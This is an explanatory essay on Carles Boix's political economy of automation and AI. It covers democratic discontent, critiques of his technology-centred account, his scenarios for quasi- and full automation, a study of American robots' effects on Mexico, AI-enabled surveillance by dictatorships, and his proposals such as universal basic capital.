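In the 2020 talk, Boix presented three signs of political trouble. In the mid-1960s, about 60 percent of Americans thought politicians cared about people like them, and now about 20 percent do. Abstention in Western Europe was about 15 percent until the early 1970s and has risen to about 33 percent, with the young and the poor the least likely to vote. The mainstream parties of the centre left and centre right used to have the support of about 70 percent of the electorate, including nonvoters, and now have about 45 percent.

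It is not clear how much of the American distrust is due to computers. In his 2023 paper, Boix puts trust at almost 80 percent in the late 1950s. If this is comparable with the figures in the talk, about a third of the fall had already happened by the mid-1960s, when wages were growing quickly and inequality was low. He also notes that part of the later decline coincided with the Vietnam War. In Finland, which adopted the same technology, trust has risen and stands at about 40 percent.

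The mainstream parties hardly responded. Their programs had converged by the late 1980s and stayed close afterwards. Boix suggests that pension costs and the pressures of globalization may have limited what they could do, but he thinks electoral incentives also mattered. Many dissatisfied people had stopped voting, which did not hurt the mainstream parties relative to their rivals because elections are decided by shares of the votes cast. The mainstream share held steady at around 80 percent until the financial crisis of 2007–08.

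By a rough calculation from his figures, 80 percent of the votes cast equals 68 percent of the electorate when 15 percent of people abstain, and 54 percent when 33 percent abstain. Abstention alone could therefore have reduced these parties' support in the electorate by 14 points without changing any election result. For their support to fall to 45 percent, their share of the votes cast must also have dropped, to about two-thirds. That drop did lose them elections, and most of it came after the crisis.

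By then other politicians were competing for dissatisfied voters. For decades parties had mainly fought over taxes and spending, because middle-class and working-class voters had similar views on trade and immigration. Then automation and foreign competition hurt industrial workers, and many turned against globalization. New parties promised to reverse it, and people in the poorest fifth became two or three times as likely to vote for them as people in the richest fifth.

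Boix prefers to call these parties anti-globalization or nationalist movements rather than populist ones. He adds that proportional representation made it easier for them to win seats, while Britain's single-member districts held back the UK Independence Party until the Brexit referendum gave its voters another outlet.

### Is technology really the cause?

The sociologist Timur Ergen thinks Boix attributes too much to technology. Ergen (2020), in *Von Manchester über Detroit ins Silicon Valley*, values how the book combines research on elections, economics and the history of technology, but finds its history surprisingly superficial. He objects that Boix dismisses the main rival explanations for the upheavals since the 1970s in only six pages. These include Wolfgang Streeck's argument that capitalism has structural problems, Adam Przeworski's emphasis on neoliberal political forces, and the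 work of Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson on elites. As Ergen reads him, Boix treats the market reforms of the period as appropriate responses to a changed economy, when they could equally be political choices.

Much of this disagreement is about the trade-off between jobs and equality, which was already central to Boix's first book and which he argues computers have made harsher. His evidence shows that governments have some choice, since incomes diverged most in the most deregulated economies. But he points out that private employment grew weakly in the European countries where earnings inequality stayed the same. Ergen cites Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which may have combined equality with efficiency. Boix mentions these countries but does not regard them as real exceptions. If they are, governments have more freedom than he allows.

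Ergen also thinks that Boix, like much of the field, looks for the future of capitalism in its most glamorous places. Ergen would pay as much attention to declining industrial towns and badly paid service jobs. This is a fair criticism of a book about political discontent, because many discontented people live in those towns or work in those jobs.

Torben Iversen and David Soskice, who had already challenged Boix on electoral systems, also disagree with him about something more basic. In June 2020, *Perspectives on Politics* published their review of his book, *Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, and his reply, *Response to Torben Iversen and David Soskice’s review*.

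In their book *Democracy and Prosperity* (2019), Iversen and Soskice argue that democracy and advanced capitalism strengthen each other. Knowledge-based firms depend on skilled people who cluster in particular cities, so they cannot easily leave a country whose policies they dislike. Educated voters also reward governments that keep the economy growing. Boix's 2003 model assumed almost the opposite about firms, that know-how is easy to move. He also thinks the postwar harmony between capitalism and democracy came from particular conditions that new technology can undo. Iversen and Soskice consider it much more durable. In their view, a government that neglects the losers from technological change probably does so because its middle-class voters allow it, not because mobile firms leave it no alternative.

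## What does he expect automation and AI to do to democracy?

Boix does not forecast what AI will do to democracy, because he thinks nobody knows how far or how fast the technology will go. In his 2020 talk for GovAI, he showed a chart of published predictions of when AI would replace human work. The dates ranged from 2020 to the end of the century, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had given several different ones.

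Allan Dafoe, who hosted the talk, said *Democracy and Redistribution* influenced his choice of field. He read it in 2003 while deciding between economics, political science and sociology, and it led him to see political science as a place to ask big questions, such as how AI will affect institutions and inequality.

Boix told the audience that the outcome depends on labor demand, labor supply, the concentration of capital, and the political response in rich and poor countries. Demand and supply set wages, and the ownership of capital determines who receives the rest of the income. Governments can change the result, for example through taxes or schooling. He explored what this might mean for AI in his 2021 chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

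### Who gains and who loses?

In the chapter, Boix compares two scenarios. Under quasi-automation, AI replaces all workers except the very highly skilled. He considers this the most probable outcome but gives no date for it. Under full automation, AI replaces all labor in production and distribution.

| | Quasi-automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | Gain | Gain strongly |
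| Highly educated workers | Gain | Lose |
| Other workers | Lose | Lose |
| Average income in rich countries | Rises | Rises |
| Average income in poorer countries | Stays flat or falls | Stays flat or falls |
| Inequality | High | Extreme, if capital is expensive |
| Asset specificity | Falls | Falls steeply |

In both scenarios, firms replace workers with machines once the machines cost less, and the owners keep more of the revenue. Boix saw signs that this had begun. American workers received about 64 percent of national income for much of the postwar period and 58 percent from the mid-1980s. Their share in research-intensive industries fell from 80 percent in the mid-1970s to 60 percent in 2011, while it did not change in other industries. These figures predate modern AI, so they mostly reflect earlier computers and machinery.

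Boix is less sure who will own the machines. If AI is expensive to develop, a few very rich people will. If it becomes as cheap as a mobile phone, almost anyone could set up an automated workshop, and the economy might resemble the networks of craftsmen in European towns before industrialization. He found examples of both tendencies in 2021. Google had over 90 percent of the market for internet search, while the outsourcing company Topcoder offered clients about 1.5 million freelancers.

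People still own and direct the machines in both scenarios. Boix does not discuss loss of control over AI or catastrophic risk from it in the chapter or the talk. He comes closest in a footnote about central planning, where he says that if AI could gather and use information as well as markets do, the state could replace the market. Whoever controlled the state would then control incomes and property, so people would have far more to lose in an election.

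### Is creative work safe?

The quasi-automation scenario relies on a 2017 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated how easily computers could take over different occupations. They rated transport, office support and production jobs as high risk, and specialist jobs that involve developing new ideas as low risk. Boix noted that such estimates vary enormously. The World Bank estimated that automation could replace 50 to 60 percent of jobs in Europe and the United States over the coming decades, while in another study only 9 percent of jobs in OECD countries were rated highly automatable.

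Frey and Osborne published their ranking before chatbots that can write essays and code were widely used, so it is no longer a reliable guide to what machines can do. If AI takes over highly educated work before plumbing or care work, the result will fit neither of Boix's scenarios. Professionals would lose out while many manual workers kept their jobs. Wages could become more equal even as the owners of capital grew richer relative to everyone else.

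The political response might also be faster. In Boix's account, mainstream parties neglected people who lost out from automation partly because many had stopped voting. Professionals usually vote, so governments would have more reason to help them. But even if a machine can do a task, employers may not have cut the job, and only employment figures by skill can show whether they have.

### Why does he expect rich democracies to survive?

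Boix thinks a full democratic crisis in the rich countries is unlikely. AI should raise their incomes, and owners of know-how can easily move it abroad, so they have less to fear from a majority that wants to tax them. Greater inequality makes a crisis more likely. He does not discuss here that if owners can escape taxes, governments have less money to compensate those who lose out.

He has changed his emphasis on what protects rich democracies. In the 2020 talk, he preferred the explanation that development had protected them by making societies more equal, in which case AI could remove that protection. A year later, he put more weight on high income itself, citing his study with Beramendi and Stegmueller. He also thinks people tolerate inequality that they consider fair. In laboratory experiments, participants generally share money equally but accept unequal shares when the money rewards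 effort.

His other reason for optimism is re-equilibration. When a shock harms enough voters, politicians who want to be re-elected have to respond, perhaps by paying for retraining or blocking the technology. A successful response keeps people loyal to democracy. Boix expects this to work only if the shock is not too large or abrupt.

In the earlier example, five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. With a 25 percent tax and equal shares of the proceeds, they end up with 17.5, 25, 32.5, 40 and 85. Suppose AI doubles total income but halves what the three poorest earn, so that incomes become 5, 10, 15, 50 and 320. If voters raise the tax to 30 percent, all five end up better off than before, with 27.5, 31, 34.5, 59 and 248. But the richest person now loses 72 to redistribution, compared with 15 before AI, and so has more reason to fight it.

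Boix worries that AI owners will use campaign contributions, lobbying and personal connections to influence politics. In the United States, the richest 0.01 percent of households gave 10 to 15 percent of all federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2012. Their donations once roughly equaled those of trade unions but were four times as large by 2012. This concentration of donations predates modern AI, and donations don't prove influence. Boix also cites Larry Bartels's finding that members of Congress hold views closer to those of their wealthy constituents than to those of poorer ones.

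Even an uncorrupted democracy might find AI harder to manage than earlier technologies. Twentieth-century firms needed a healthy, educated workforce, so they had a reason to support spending on schools and hospitals. AI firms that hire only a fraction of the population have much less reason to. Voters without access to well-paid AI jobs may ask for money instead of training. Business and labor would then have less in common than they did under the Detroit model.

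### Why does he expect poorer countries to fare worse?

Many poorer countries industrialized by offering cheap labor. A factory that employs hardly anyone gains little from low wages, so its owner may prefer to build it near customers in rich countries and save on transport. Boix expects middle-income countries to lose export markets this way and perhaps stop growing. The poorest countries may never get their first factories. If machines become very cheap, these countries could still produce goods for their own populations, but workers would benefit little.

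Boix thinks governments in these countries have less money and capacity to repair the damage, so their democracies will become more fragile and dictatorships less likely to fall. He has since tested part of this argument in a study of industrial robots, which he announced on Bluesky in October 2025. A revised version followed in February 2026.

In *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production*, Boix, González-Rostani and Owen (2026) studied how American robots affected Mexico. The average price of a robot fell from over $130,000 in 1995 to under $27,000 in 2017. The United States has 295 robots per 10,000 workers and Mexico has about 59. Boix and his coauthors measured the exposure of 1,806 local labor markets using three figures for every industry: the share of local workers in its export plants in 1990, the number of robots per worker its American counterpart later added,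 and how much that counterpart relied on imports from Mexico. Other things equal, a town with 20 percent of its workers in car plants that export is ten times as exposed as one with 2 percent.

This comparison could be misleading because other events, such as a slump in American car sales, could affect both robot purchases in Detroit and jobs in Mexico. The authors therefore also estimated exposure from the spread of robots in nine European countries, which a purely American slump should not affect much. A worldwide slump in the same industry could still distort the results.

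Between 2000 and 2015, the more exposed places lost jobs and working-age residents, and their manufacturing wages grew more slowly. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with 0.28 more homicides per 10,000 people in 2018. It also raised an index of organized crime by 0.42 standard deviations and the left's share of the presidential vote by about one percentage point between 2006 and 2024. Property crime did not change, which fits the idea that people who lost factory work found jobs in organized crime.

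The results for organized crime and the change in the left's vote are statistically strong. Those for wages and homicides are significant only at the 10 percent level, so if robots had no effect, chance alone would produce results this strong up to one time in ten. The figures on the change in homicides also seem to contain an error, because the paper gives an average of 608 homicides per 10,000 people in 2018, or about 6 percent of the population.

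The findings on crime call for caution for two other reasons. The index comes from news reports, and the roughly 700 areas without any reported episode are scored as zero, so it partly measures press coverage. The most exposed cities, such as Ciudad Juárez and Tijuana, are also near the American border, where gangs compete over smuggling routes. Controlling for distance to the border and for drug routes addresses this second problem fairly well, since the findings still hold.

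The results for robots inside Mexico are harder to reconcile with the theory. Places more exposed to those robots also had weaker wage growth, but they had fewer homicides. Lower wages alone therefore can't explain the violence, and job losses may matter more. Other research also suggests that automation reduces jobs in Mexico. In an earlier version of the paper, Boix, González-Rostani and Owen (2025) cite an estimate that each extra robot per thousand American workers cuts the growth of Mexican exports per worker by 6.7 percent. Brookings' *Are robots in Michigan destroying jobs in Chihuahua* answers its title question with a qualified yes.

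The paper supports Boix's 2021 forecast that automation in rich countries would hurt workers in poorer ones. It offers less evidence on whether democracy becomes more fragile, because the discontent it measures at the polls went to Morena, a party competing in elections. Morena promised higher minimum wages, cash transfers and a larger role for the state. Its founder, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, opened a highly automated distribution center in 2020, called it "puro robot", and argued that Mexico should put its money into creating jobs. This political response looks like the beginning of re-equilibration, although the study does not test whether Morena's policies repaired the harm.

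Boix and his colleagues give three reasons why Mexican voters turned left when similar shocks in Europe and the United States helped the populist right. Latin America already had a broad left-populist tradition, an anti-immigration party has little appeal in a country that sends migrants abroad, and voters in states with weak welfare systems are drawn to minimum wages and targeted aid. Boix and his colleagues suggest looking for similar effects from AI in India and the Philippines.

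### Does AI surveillance favor dictators?

A dictator's main problem is finding out who is loyal, because people who fear the regime pretend to support it. Boix argues that AI helps by sorting through what people write and do online. The regime can then arrest a few organizers instead of punishing whole neighborhoods, which costs less and provokes less anger at home and abroad.

China is his main example. By 2017 it had 176 million surveillance cameras, many of which could turn features of passersby into data, and it had begun trials of software that recognizes particular voices in phone calls. The government also monitors social media to learn what people are unhappy about and adjust its policies before they protest. Governments can use the same technology to spread favorable news and selectively censor the rest.

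In the earlier illustration, rich people accepted democracy because they would lose 30 to redistribution, while repression would cost them 45. If surveillance cut the cost of repression to 25, they would prefer dictatorship, even with inequality and taxes unchanged.

Boix found little evidence that the internet had helped democratize any authoritarian state, although opposition movements can use digital tools too and the political scientist Larry Diamond called it a "liberation technology" in 2010. He expects AI to reinforce whatever regime a country already has, because the law can restrain governments in strong democracies but not in dictatorships. Democracies have less protection if their elected leaders have already weakened those legal restraints.

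Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. Boix's own account suggests one such weakness, which is that people who know software is monitoring their messages will hide their opinions from it, as they did from informers, and the dictator may end up with a lot of unreliable data.

### What does he propose?

Boix would start with education, so that more people could move from routine work into jobs that AI complements. He suggests active learning to prepare them for flexible, creative work. The progress of AI since 2021 could undermine this proposal more than his others, because it works only if enough such jobs remain.

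Boix proposes several ways to keep AI's owners from taking over politics. He recommends an active antitrust policy, and in the talk he favored breaking up large companies. He also wants limits on corporate donations and supports a voucher scheme by Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres. Each citizen would receive a fixed sum to give to a candidate, and private donations would pass through a blind trust so that politicians could not tell whom to reward. Higher turnout would also help, since politicians have little reason to listen to people who don't vote.

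Boix proposes curbing the abuse of surveillance through strict privacy laws and independent agencies that supervise how states and companies use personal information. He also suggests helping people in dictatorships get around censorship, for example through satellites and peer-to-peer networks.

He is wary of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He argues that it weakens the incentive to work, lets employers pay less because the state tops up wages, and gives people less reason to study. He adds that it may anger voters with permanent jobs, who support welfare states as insurance against shared risks. All four objections assume that jobs still exist, but full automation would leave no wages to top up and no careers to study for.

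Boix prefers "universal basic capital" for a world with too few jobs, an idea that resembles a proposal Thomas Paine made in the late eighteenth century. The state would give every child a sum of capital at birth, possibly funded by a tax on robots. Owners could spend only the returns, and only as adults, which would keep them from squandering the capital and give them a reason to manage it well. A grant of $100,000 growing by 4 percent a year would be worth about $203,000 when the child turned 18, and would then yield about $8,100 a year.

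The timing is a serious weakness. Boix would introduce the scheme only once AI had created a permanently unemployed class, but the first payments would come about 18 years later, to people born after the scheme began. Adults who had lost their jobs would get nothing unless the state gave them capital as well.

Boix's most ambitious proposal is for rich countries to open their borders to workers from poorer ones if AI widens the income gap between countries, which has recently narrowed. Migration might then be the main way for people in poor countries to escape poverty, and aging rich countries would need the workers. He would open the borders gradually to limit the political backlash.

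In the talk, Boix also suggested that small countries may cope better, because voters there are closer to their representatives, though he said he was not completely sure and that researchers should look into it. He had argued in a 2013 essay that free trade makes small states economically viable. Being closer to voters would give them a political advantage too. His figures show higher trust in politicians in Finland and the Netherlands than in the large European countries, but Hungary has fewer people than the Netherlands, and its size did not protect its democracy.
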